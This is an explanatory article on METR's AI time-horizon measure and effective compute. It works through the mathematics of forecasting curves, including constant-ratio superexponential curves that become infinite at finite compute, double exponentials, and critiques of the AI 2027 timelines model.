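# Superexponential models of AI capability that reach infinity at a finite effective compute

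## Time horizons, effective compute and the exponential trend

The time horizon measures AI capability by the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the working time a skilled person needs. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in 2025, and forecasters now use it to estimate when AI could take over software engineering and AI research. The time horizon of the leading systems on METR's tasks has grown exponentially, doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 and faster in more recent data.

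Forecasters disagree about how to extend that trend. Some continue the exponential, while others expect each doubling of the horizon to require less growth in effective compute than the doubling before it. Effective compute combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of the training methods. In one version of the second assumption, the horizon becomes infinite after a finite amount of growth in effective compute.

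### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, started from 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics processor. METR contracted professionals with about five years' experience on average, timed them on the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. For 21 tasks without human times, it used researchers' estimates. In November 2026 METR added tasks that it expects to take people far longer than the original ones, according to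 Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

AI agents (a model plus software that lets it run commands) then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Agents tend to pass the short tasks and fail the long ones. To find where the balance tips, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each agent's results:

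p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are parameters fitted separately for each agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 1 has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and that the two grew at almost the same rate.

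The 50% and 80% horizons are not independent measurements, because both come from a single two-parameter curve fitted to tasks that take from seconds to days. As a result, better performance can lower one of them. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although these results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The model's occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the original curve shallower, which lengthened the 50% horizon and shortened the 80% one.

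The curve also assumes that difficulty is a straight-line function of the logarithm of human time, so that going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big a step for an AI as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and estimated how difficulty depends on human time from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and was close to a straight line elsewhere, which makes the step from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The horizon of a model that improved at a steady rate would therefore double quickly between 2 and 30 minutes and more slowly after that, because of the particular tasks used.

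### What the number leaves out

One of the original paper's main authors, in a later note for METR, describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon does not mean that an AI works alone for two hours, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to the FAQ on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Because the labour must be serial, a thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, as a thousand people could do them side by side. METR's example of a long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

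GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but it did not have an even chance of success on every task of about that length. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The human times also come from people who are new to the task. When Kwa and colleagues timed fixes to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, since a program can check whether they were completed successfully. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that progress on real work is slower. He cites OpenAI's internal data, which at 80% success showed far slower growth between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. If he is right, a curve through METR's horizons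 may have the correct shape and still give the wrong date for the automation of real research.

### Effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Software efficiency rises when better architectures, training methods or other improvements let the developer get an equally good model from fewer operations. Effective compute, E, is the product of the two, and equals the compute that a fixed reference method would need to match the model.

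Suppose a company trains this year's model with 3 times the compute of last year's, using methods that are 4 times as efficient. The new model has 3 × 4 = 12 times the effective compute. It should be about as capable as a model trained with last year's methods and 12 times last year's compute.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write the horizon as a function of this product. So does the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, in its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Nobody can observe E directly. Outsiders can estimate training compute fairly well, but they have to infer efficiency. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency grows about 3.5 times a year, but they used their own model of horizons to get that figure, so it is hard to use as evidence when testing such models.

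Forecasters plot capability against the logarithm of E because both parts of E, compute and software, grow by multiplication. On a log scale, tripling compute adds the same distance wherever it happens, and the contributions of compute and software add up. The log scale also keeps the models distinguishable. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and early 2025, the compute behind the most impressive language models grew at least 10,000-fold, and the 50% horizon went from 2 seconds to about 110 minutes, so nearly all of those models would overlap near zero on a linear axis.

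### The exponential trend is a power law

On the exponential trend, every doubling of the horizon takes the same growth in log effective compute. Call that growth c, and measure it in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If the horizon is H₀ when effective compute is E₀, then raising effective compute to E pays for log₁₀(E/E₀)/c doublings, which gives

H = H₀ × (E/E₀)^γ, with γ = log₁₀(2)/c

So H is a power of E. The trend is called "exponential" because, if log E rises steadily over time, H grows exponentially.

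To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the example above, and the horizon doubles twice a year. Each doubling then requires E to grow by a factor of √12, or about 3.5, so c is about 0.54 and γ is about 0.56.

| Horizon | Effective compute (start = 1) | Time, if E grows twelvefold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 1 | 0 |
| 2 hours | 3.5 | 6 months |
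| 4 hours | 12 | 1 year |
| 16 hours | 144 | 2 years |
| 1,024 hours | about 249,000 | 5 years |

The table could be extended indefinitely, because the formula gives a finite H for any finite E. Each doubling of the horizon takes another 0.54 orders of magnitude of effective compute, so an infinite horizon would require infinite effective compute. Any other constant γ would change the compute needed per doubling, but an infinite horizon would still require an infinite amount.

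Errors in the human times have a limited effect on this picture. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. In the formula, such an error changes H₀ but barely changes γ. An error that grows with task length could affect γ more, for instance if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

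Whitfill and colleagues argue from two trends that H is a power of E. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon grew at a constant rate and compute grew at a roughly constant rate. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that software efficiency depends on the compute available for experiments, which makes its growth rate constant too. If log H and log E are both linear in time, then log H is linear in log E, which means H follows a power law in E.

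Whitfill and colleagues then looked for the same line in data where time plays no role. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 each come in several sizes, trained with much the same methods but different amounts of compute. After allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope accounted for 91% of the remaining variation in log horizon. The figure rose to 95% when they corrected for sizes that had an inefficient balance of data and parameters. The fit covers a respectable range of training compute, about four orders of magnitude, but it rests on only two families, and the horizons come partly from other benchmarks. They do not call it decisive. The points also flatten a little at the top, which would mean that each doubling of the horizon takes a larger multiple of compute than the last.

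### Effective compute as months of progress

Few people have an intuition for 0.54 orders of magnitude of effective compute, so forecasters often convert such a span into time by dividing it by the recent yearly growth of log₁₀ E. In the table, log₁₀ E grows by about 1.08 a year, so 0.54 orders of magnitude is "six months of recent progress".

The conversion introduces no error while the growth rate holds. If growth in log E fell to half its recent rate, the next doubling would still require six months of progress at the recent rate, but would take twelve months to arrive. Using OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues get a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, whereas a simple extension of the trend gives 2029. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute in the same way in both cases, and the date is later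 because the developer takes longer to accumulate that compute.

### Cheaper doublings and faster research

The pace of horizon growth is the product of two rates:

doublings per year = (doublings per order of magnitude of E) × (orders of magnitude of E per year)

With the numbers above, that is about 1.85 × 1.08 = 2.

AI systems that help with AI research raise the second rate. Developers find efficiency gains sooner, so E grows faster and the times in the table's right-hand column shrink, while the middle column stays the same. A curve that is superexponential in effective compute changes the middle column, because the step from 512 hours to 1,024 takes less growth in log E than the step from 1 hour to 2. Either change bends the horizon upward when it is plotted against date, so that plot alone cannot show which one is responsible.

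METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a recent example of faster research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had been gaining on a combined benchmark index at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. Outsiders cannot check all of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Taken at face value, the findings are a reason to expect E to grow faster per year, but not to think that doubling the time horizon now needs less growth in E.

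In 2025, Kwa and colleagues listed the automation of AI research and the "infinite" horizon of a fully general AI as separate things that could steepen the trend. Researchers still disagree about whether each doubling takes less effective compute as horizons lengthen, even if AI does nothing to speed up AI research.

The AI Futures Project assumes in its main forecasts that time horizons become infinite at a finite level of effective compute, because it expects some AI system to eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. The blogger titotal has criticised the superexponential curve in the group's earlier model, used for its *AI 2027* scenario, as poorly justified. In a later note on time horizons, a METR staff member calls the argument for an eventual infinite horizon a good one, but warns that there is little data on how superexponential the growth will be, and that changing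 this one setting can shift the AI Futures forecast for fully automated coding by about two decades.

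## The constant-ratio curve and the point where it becomes infinite

If each doubling of the time horizon needs a fixed fraction, below 1, of the growth in log effective compute that the previous doubling needed, the horizon becomes infinite at a finite effective compute. That fraction is the doubling ratio, d. If d is 0.92 and the first doubling needs 5.5 months of recent progress, the second needs 0.92 × 5.5 = 5.06 months, the third 4.66 months, and so on. These amounts shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to about 69 months.

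The months here and below are months of progress at the recent rate, not calendar months, unless the text says otherwise.

### Adding up the doublings

Let x be the growth in log effective compute since the start, and D the amount that the first doubling needs. After n doublings,

x = D + Dd + Dd² + … + Dd^(n−1)

This is a geometric series, a sum in which each term is a fixed multiple of the one before. Multiplying both sides by d gives Dd + Dd² + … + Dd^n. Subtracting that from the original cancels every term except the first and the last, which leaves x − dx = D − Dd^n, and so

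x = D(1 − d^n)/(1 − d)

If d is below 1, d^n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and x approaches

x* = D/(1 − d)

The total for infinitely many doublings is the amount needed for the first doubling divided by the fraction by which that amount shrinks with each later doubling. If D is 5.5 months and d is 0.92, each doubling needs 8% less than the one before, so x* is 5.5/0.08 = 68.75 months.

The critical effective compute, E*, is the effective compute at that point. With x in orders of magnitude, E* = E₀ × 10^(x*). If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the earlier illustration, 68.75 months of growth multiplies it by a large but finite factor of about 1.5 million.

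At the start, 68.75 months remain before the curve becomes infinite. The first doubling takes 5.5 of them, which is 8%. That leaves 63.25 months, and the second doubling takes 5.06 of those, again 8%. Every doubling takes 8% of the time that remains, so no finite number of doublings uses all of it.

The table follows the example, starting from a one-hour horizon. A working year is 2,000 hours, as in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which describes the timelines model behind *AI 2027*.

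| Doublings | Horizon | Months for the latest doubling | Total months, d = 0.92 | Total months, exponential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 hours | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 8 hours | 4.7 | 15.2 | 16.5 |
| 6 | 64 hours | 3.6 | 27.1 | 33 |
| 9 | 512 hours | 2.8 | 36.3 | 49.5 |
| 12 | 4,096 hours (about 2 working years) | 2.2 | 43.5 | 66 |
| 18 | 262,144 hours (about 131 working years) | 1.3 | 53.4 | 99 |
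| 24 | 16.8 million hours (about 8,400 working years) | 0.8 | 59.5 | 132 |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | Approaches 0 | 68.75 | No finite total |

The two curves are 1.3 months apart after three doublings and almost 46 months apart after 18, because a doubling always takes 5.5 months on the exponential curve but by then takes only 1.3 months on the constant-ratio curve. One month of progress before x*, the horizon is more than 900 billion working years and the next doubling takes 8% of a month, or about two and a half days.

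### A formula for the horizon

The sum gives the progress needed for a chosen number of doublings. To get the horizon at a chosen x, turn it round. Because x* = D/(1 − d), the sum is the same as x = x*(1 − d^n), and therefore

d^n = 1 − x/x*

The right-hand side is the fraction of the distance that remains. Taking logarithms gives n = ln(1 − x/x*)/ln d, and putting that into H = H₀ × 2^n gives

H = H₀(1 − x/x*)^(−k), with k = ln 2/ln(1/d)

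The horizon is the starting horizon divided by the k-th power of the remaining fraction, so it goes to infinity as that fraction falls to zero.

The exponent k is the number of doublings it takes to halve the remaining distance to x*. For d = 0.92, k is about 8.3. At about 34 months, halfway to x*, the horizon has therefore doubled 8.3 times and is roughly 318 hours. Another 17 months halves the remaining distance again and multiplies the horizon by 318 again, to about 101,000 hours.

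The formula also covers horizons between the whole doublings. Going from 3 hours to 6 takes 0.92 times as much progress as going from 1.5 hours to 3, just as going from 4 hours to 8 takes 0.92 times as much as going from 2 to 4.

Lifland and Jurkovic described their curve in words. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal found the geometric sum in their code and rearranged it into an equation for the horizon. As titotal points out, "superexponential" does not name a particular curve, because infinitely many curves grow faster than an exponential. Some of them, unlike Lifland and Jurkovic's, stay finite at every finite x.

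### How the growth rate depends on the horizon

Differentiating the formula gives the rate at which the horizon grows as log effective compute rises:

dH/dx = (k/x*) × H × (H/H₀)^(1/k)

The rate is therefore proportional to H^(1 + 1/k). On the exponential trend, it is proportional to H itself, so doubling the horizon doubles the hours gained per unit of progress. On the constant-ratio curve with d = 0.92, the exponent is about 1.12. Doubling the horizon then multiplies the rate by 2/0.92, or about 2.17, because the next doubling adds twice as many hours and takes 0.92 times as much progress.

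Any constant exponent above 1, including 1.12, makes the horizon infinite at a finite x. An exponent of 1.01 corresponds to a d of about 0.993, and few people could tell that curve from an exponential trend by eye. Its horizon still becomes infinite, but at an x* of about 145 times D, or 66 years of recent progress if D is 5.5 months.

### When d is 1 or more

At d = 1, every doubling needs the same amount D, so x = nD and

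H = H₀ × 2^(x/D)

This is the exponential trend that Whitfill and colleagues assume, written in terms of x. At d = 1, the formula for x* gives D/0, which has no finite value. As d rises towards 1, x* grows without limit and the constant-ratio curve approaches the exponential one.

If d is above 1, each doubling needs more progress than the last, and the horizon grows more slowly than an exponential. The same algebra gives

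H = H₀(1 + (d − 1)x/D)^(ln 2/ln d)

The bracket now grows with x instead of shrinking to zero, so the horizon keeps rising but stays finite. If D is 5.5 months, 18 doublings take about 206 months when d is 1.08, 99 months when d is 1, and 53 months when d is 0.92.

Forecasters consider subexponential, exponential and superexponential growth all possible. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic each put a 10% chance on subexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% longer than the last. They divided the rest between exponential growth and superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) lets users replace its default curve with an exponential or subexponential one.

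### How D and d set the position of infinity

The doubling ratio sets k by itself, while x* depends on both d and D:

| d | k | x* as a multiple of D | x* if D = 5.5 months | x* if D = 4 months | Months for 18 doublings if D = 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 36.7 | 26.7 | 34.7 |
| 0.90 | 6.6 | 10 | 55 | 40 | 46.7 |
| 0.92 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 68.75 | 50 | 53.4 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 20 | 110 | 80 | 66.3 |

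Changing D stretches or squeezes the curve without changing its shape. The AI Futures Project mentions a recent doubling time of about 4 months, which seems to apply to the period since companies began scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). If the first doubling takes 4 months instead of 5.5 and d stays at 0.92, x* falls from 68.75 months to 50, and the 18 doublings take about 39 months instead of 53.

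Small changes in d can matter more, because x* depends on the difference between d and 1. Raising d from 0.90 to 0.95 changes d by less than 6%, but it halves the saving on each doubling and so doubles x*. The total for 18 doublings rises only from about 47 months to 66. A forecast of when AI will pass a long but finite horizon is therefore less sensitive to d than x* is, though still quite sensitive.

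Lifland and Jurkovic gave D a median of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9. In the April version they fixed the saving at 10%, so x* was always ten times D. That puts x* at 45 months at the median and 25 to 90 months across the interval. titotal objected that the saving was one of the most influential numbers in the model and that they had given it no uncertainty. Lifland added uncertainty to the saving in an update that May.

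### Why the starting horizon hardly matters

x* doesn't depend on H₀ or on the horizon that a forecaster wants AI to reach. titotal pointed out that with the *AI 2027* settings, the curve would pass a target of a trillion years in less than 45 months of progress even if AI started with a horizon of a nanosecond, as long as D and d stayed the same.

A Reddit user tried a version of this on the full simulation, changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a "superhuman coder" (the model's milestone for AI that does all the coding of an AI company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply) was still around the middle of 2026, while the median was 2035. The median is a weaker test of this curve because about half of the simulation's runs use an exponential or subexponential curve, on which each extra doubling takes at least as long as the one before.

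Part of the strangeness of this result comes from holding D fixed. Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes. If a single constant-ratio curve with d = 0.9 ran through both points, and the doubling from 15 minutes took 4.5 months, the doubling from 15 nanoseconds would have taken about 196 months. Lowering the starting horizon while leaving D at 4.5 months puts the AI on a different curve, on which very short horizons double as quickly as 15-minute ones do on the original.

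Anyone who changes the starting horizon by a large factor should also re-estimate D. Lifland says in the May 2025 update that a forecaster who starts from a much lower horizon should also lower the probability of superexponential growth there. He replaced the fixed probability at the start with a schedule in which superexponential growth becomes more likely as horizons lengthen. This handles the nanosecond case better than it handles a smaller, more ordinary error in the starting horizon. If a forecaster has the right doubling time but a starting horizon four times too long, correcting the horizon adds two doublings before the same target. In the worked example, going from 18 doublings to 20 adds only 2.4 months, compared with 11 months on the exponential trend.

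The target matters just as little when it is far away. In the original *AI 2027* model, Lifland's median for the horizon that a superhuman coder needs was 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Starting from 15 minutes with a D of 4.5 months, the constant-ratio curve reaches 10 years after about 37 months of progress and 1,200 years after about 41. The upper bound is 120 times the median, but the curve reaches it only about four months later. On the exponential trend, the difference would be 31 months.

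### Three meanings of "each doubling takes 10% less"

A verbal description of the curve can leave unclear which quantity shrinks from one doubling to the next. It could be the increase in log effective compute, the increase in raw effective compute, or the calendar time, and each gives a different forecast. The example shows how much the forecasts differ, again assuming that each doubling takes 8% less than the one before and that effective compute grows twelvefold a year.

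On the curve derived above, each doubling takes less log effective compute than the one before. The first doubling multiplies effective compute by 3.12, the second by 2.85 and the third by 2.62. The multipliers shrink towards 1, and the curve reaches infinity at about 1.5 million times the starting effective compute.

Here each doubling requires 8% less additional raw effective compute than the last. The first doubling takes effective compute from 1 to 3.12, an addition of 2.12. The second adds 1.95, and the third adds 1.80. All the additions together bring effective compute to only about 27.5 times its starting level, which a developer whose effective compute grows twelvefold a year reaches in 16 months. Even if every doubling required the same addition, growth would be superexponential, because that developer would make each addition in less time than the last.

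If each doubling takes less calendar time than the last, the first takes 5.5 months and the second 5.06, regardless of how effective compute grows. The curve then reaches infinity on a fixed date, 68.75 months after the start.

While log effective compute grows steadily, saving 8% of it gives the same dates as saving 8% of calendar time. They come apart when the pace changes. Suppose growth in log effective compute changes after 36 months, either because companies run short of money for chips or because AI begins to speed up research:

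| What each doubling saves 8% of | Infinity at a steady pace | If the pace halves after month 36 | If the pace doubles after month 36 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log effective compute | 69 months | 102 months | 52 months |
| Raw effective compute | 16 months | 16 months | 16 months |
| Calendar time | 69 months | 69 months | 69 months |

*Timelines Forecast* says that "each successive doubling takes 10% less time", and its simulation measures that time in months of AI progress at the 2024 rate, not in calendar months. This fits the explanation in the same passage that superexponential growth means needing less "AI progress" to go from one month to two than from one hour to two. The simulation first calculates how many of these "2024-months" the doublings would take, then moves through them at a varying rate. AI research assistance raises that rate, and a slowdown in compute growth lowers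 it from 2029.

A 2024-month is effectively a fixed amount of growth in log effective compute, because Lifland and Jurkovic count both compute and better algorithms as sources of progress. So *AI 2027* coded a saving in log effective compute, despite the word "time". titotal's equation uses calendar time because it describes the curve before the simulation adjusts the pace. The equation matches the code's first step, but dates read from it leave out the later speed-ups and slowdowns.

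The December 2025 model still applies the saving to log effective compute. The AI Futures Project calls the model's median growth "superexponential-in-effective-compute" and describes the superexponential version of the *AI 2027* model in the same words. The log reading fits the new model's exponential setting, which extends METR's trend, although the phrase alone could also mean raw effective compute. Under steady growth, equal steps reproduce an exponential trend only if they are steps in log effective compute. In a 2026 update to the model, the AI Futures Project also names log effective compute when it compares the shape of the horizon trend with that of another measure.

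### What the formula gives beyond x*

Past x*, 1 − x/x* is negative, and the formula raises it to the power −k. If k is not a whole number, the answer is a complex number, one that includes a multiple of the square root of −1. In the worked example, 80 months of progress gives a horizon of about 1.9 million − 2.9 million × √−1 hours. titotal got a similarly meaningless answer when entering 2030 into the equation with the *AI 2027* settings.

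A whole-number k can be worse, because the answer may look reasonable. If d is 0.917 instead of 0.92, k is 8, and a negative number raised to an even power is positive. The formula then gives a horizon of about 294,000 hours at 80 months and 222 hours at 100 months, so a more capable AI appears to have a much shorter horizon. A programmer would see no warning in those numbers that the calculation had passed the point where the horizon becomes infinite, which is at 66 months for this d.

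Lifland and Jurkovic's code avoids the problem by starting from a required horizon, converting it into a number of doublings and calculating the progress needed. Any finite horizon takes a finite number of doublings, so the result is always below x*. titotal accepts that the curve could be a fair approximation over a short range, and notes that the *AI 2027* forecast switches to another method once AI reaches the required horizon. The formula does not give an infinite horizon to AIs beyond E*, so a forecaster who wants them all to have one has to add that as a separate rule.

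## Other curves that grow faster than an exponential

Two superexponential curves can stay close for many doublings even if only one of them becomes infinite. For example, a curve that always stays finite can match the first two doublings of the constant-ratio curve with d = 0.92 and reach a horizon of 131 working years only eight months of progress later than that curve does.

### When a curve becomes infinite

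Each doubling of the horizon requires some growth in log effective compute, again measured in months of progress at the recent rate. A curve becomes infinite at a finite x exactly when the growth required for all its doublings adds up to a finite total. If the total is 69 months, the horizon passes every finite length within 69 months of such progress. If the total is infinite, the horizon stays finite after any finite amount of progress, because that progress is enough for only a finite number of doublings.

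Doubling times that shrink towards zero can still have an infinite total. Suppose the first doubling takes 1 month, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. The third and fourth together take more than half a month, since 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1/4 + 1/4. The next four also take more than half a month, since each takes at least 1/8, and so do the eight after that, since each takes at least 1/16. Each further group, with twice as many doublings as the one before, adds more than half a month, so the total grows without limit.

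The early doublings don't affect whether a curve reaches infinity at a finite effective compute. Changing the effective compute needed for the first hundred doublings changes the total by a finite amount, which cannot make a finite total infinite or an infinite total finite.

### Double exponential and log-quadratic curves

Suppose that after n doublings the next one costs D/(1 + an), where a is a positive number. These costs fall in the same way as 1, 1/2, 1/3, so their total is infinite. Treating n as continuous gives x = (D/a) ln(1 + an), and solving for n gives

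H = H₀ × 2^((e^(ax/D) − 1)/a)

This is a double exponential, because the number of doublings grows exponentially with x. It eventually outpaces every exponential trend but is finite at every finite x.

With D at 5.5 months and a at 0.087, the second doubling takes 5.06 months, the same as on the constant-ratio curve with d = 0.92. After that, the doubling time falls more slowly than on that curve. The 18th doubling takes 2.2 months instead of 1.3, and all 18 take about 61 months instead of 53. (The continuous formula gives 60, because the doubling time also falls within each doubling.) At 69 months, when the constant-ratio curve becomes infinite, the double exponential has a horizon of about 1,600 working years.

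Squaring the denominator makes the total number of months finite. If the months needed for each doubling fall as D/(1 + an)², with a set to 0.043 so that the second doubling still takes 5.06 months, the curve becomes infinite at about 132 months. The first 18 doublings take 58 months, which is closer to the double exponential's figure than to the constant-ratio curve's.

A gentler option is to make log H quadratic in x:

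H = H₀ × 2^(bx + qx²), with b and q positive

When x is large, the squared term dominates and n is roughly qx², so n doublings take about √(n/q). That grows without limit as n increases, so this curve doesn't reach infinity at any finite x either. If b and q are chosen to give the same first two doublings, 18 doublings take 66 months.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Toby Ord, 2026) uses such a curve as a warning. If some measure of intelligence grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would never become infinite, though many readers of the economics literature would expect it to do so on some date.

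### Curves that change course

A curve can also switch once from one exponential to a faster one. If the first m doublings take time D each and all later ones take a shorter time D₂, then n doublings take mD + (n − m)D₂. This total also grows without limit as n increases. With three doublings at 5.5 months and the rest at 3 months, 18 doublings take 61.5 months, almost exactly as long as with the double exponential.

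Kwa and colleagues considered a change of this kind when they asked why horizons seemed to be growing faster after 2024. One possible cause was reinforcement learning that trains models to take many steps towards a goal. They thought this would probably raise the growth rate, but that it might be a one-time boost. A change in the growth rate would affect forecasts much more. Starting from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1, with a doubling time of 218 days, they calculated that AI would reach a one-month horizon in about 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon delayed that by 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long delayed it by 4.8 years.

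Other forecasters expect an exponential that turns superexponential only at some threshold. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds it plausible that an AI able to do weeks of real-world work would need only slight changes to do years of it. If the first m doublings cost D each and a constant-ratio curve takes over from there, the curve becomes infinite at

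x* = mD + D/(1 − d)

If the change comes at 32 hours, just under a working week, x* is about 96 months and 18 doublings take 73 months. But according to the post, METR's tasks are easier for AI than real work of the same length, so the measured horizon could already be several months when AI first manages a week of real work. If the change comes at 512 hours instead, or about three working months, 18 doublings take 86 months.

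A comment on another LessWrong post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, predicts exponential growth "until the last few doublings". If doublings start to get shorter only after the first 15, 18 doublings take about 98 months, one month less than on the plain exponential. The curve still reaches infinity, at 151 months.

The AI Futures Project uses a similar shape for uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up work. In its 2026 update, uplift grows roughly exponentially while AI is far from the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of an AI company's coding. As AI gets closer, each doubling takes less time than the last, because the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve with a ceiling above 100% and so crosses 100% at a definite point. If the ceiling were exactly 100%, people would always stay better at some important coding tasks.

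Finally, a curve can steepen for a while and then level off. One way to write this is to add a ceiling of N doublings to the double exponential, so that after n doublings the next costs

D/((1 + an)(1 − n/N))

With N = 24 and the same first two doublings, the time per doubling falls to 4 months at the ninth doubling and then rises. The 18th doubling takes 5.7 months, longer than the first, and the 24th takes 32 months. After that the horizon stays at about 8,400 working years. Someone who saw only the first nine doublings would see a superexponential curve.

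*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's original data, from Kwa and colleagues, and concludes that a plateau is plausible. The fit does not include the 12-hour horizon that METR later measured for Claude Opus 4.6.

The table lists the curves in order of how soon they reach 18 doublings. All start with a doubling of 5.5 months.

| Curve | Months for 6 doublings | Months for 18 doublings | Becomes infinite at |
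| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant-ratio, d = 0.92 | 27.1 | 53 | 69 months |
| Costs falling as D/(1 + an)² | 27.3 | 58 | 132 months |
| Double exponential | 27.5 | 61 | Never |
| Exponential, 3-month doublings after the third | 25.5 | 61.5 | Never |
| Log H quadratic in x | 27.9 | 66 | Never |
| Constant-ratio after 32 hours | 33 | 73 | 96 months |
| Steepening, then levelling off | 28.2 | 81 | Never |
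| Exponential | 33 | 99 | Never |

### Dates depend on how fast the costs shrink

Curves that become infinite and curves that stay finite are mixed together in this table, and changing their parameters can reverse the order. For example, a constant-ratio curve with d = 0.99, which becomes infinite at 550 months, takes 91 months to complete 18 doublings, while a double exponential with a = 0.2 takes only 44 months even though it never becomes infinite.

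A forecast of when AI will reach a long but finite horizon depends on how much effective compute the doublings up to that horizon require, while the doublings after it determine whether the curve becomes infinite. A forecaster who expects each doubling to require much less effective compute than the last can therefore forecast early dates without believing that the horizon becomes infinite. One who does believe this still has to say how quickly the required compute shrinks.

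Experiments that change the doubling ratio, d, don't isolate the effect of the infinity. According to *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, changing d from 0.92 to 1 in the AI Futures model moves superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. The change removes the infinity, but in the worked example it also makes the 18th doubling four times as hard. A double exponential with the same early doublings would keep most of the easier doublings, and probably much of the earlier date, without any infinity.

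### Ord's three kinds of growth

Ord sorts growth into exponential growth, growth that is faster but always finite, and singular growth, which becomes infinite at a finite point. He writes about a capability A that improves itself over time, at a rate f(A). Gaining a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to go from A₀ to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from A₀ upwards. Growth is singular if that integral is finite and f(A) is always positive. This is the finite-sum test with tiny steps in place of doublings, and it works just as well for H as a function of x:

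| Rate of growth, dH/dx, in proportion to | Cost of the nth doubling, for large n | Kind of growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H | Constant | Exponential |
| H log H | Falls as 1/n | Double exponential, always finite |
| H log H log log H | Falls as 1/(n log n) | Triple exponential, always finite |
| H (log H)² | Falls as 1/n² | Singular |
| H^(1 + ε), with ε above 0 | Falls by a fixed ratio | Singular; this is the constant-ratio curve |

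Economists usually write f(A) as kA^r. Growth is then singular for every r above 1, which rules out superexponential growth that always stays finite. Other formulas allow it, such as Ord's example of A AI researchers who each contribute in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another, making their total output proportional to A log A. Ord accepts that the range of formulas between exponential and singular growth is narrow, and that duplicated work or a shortage of good ideas could easily push growth out of it.

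Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, use the same integral test and propose estimating the exponent r from records of how fast capability grows at each level. If the growth rate is at least proportional to capability raised to a power above 1, capability becomes infinite in finite time, and they give an upper bound on how long that takes.

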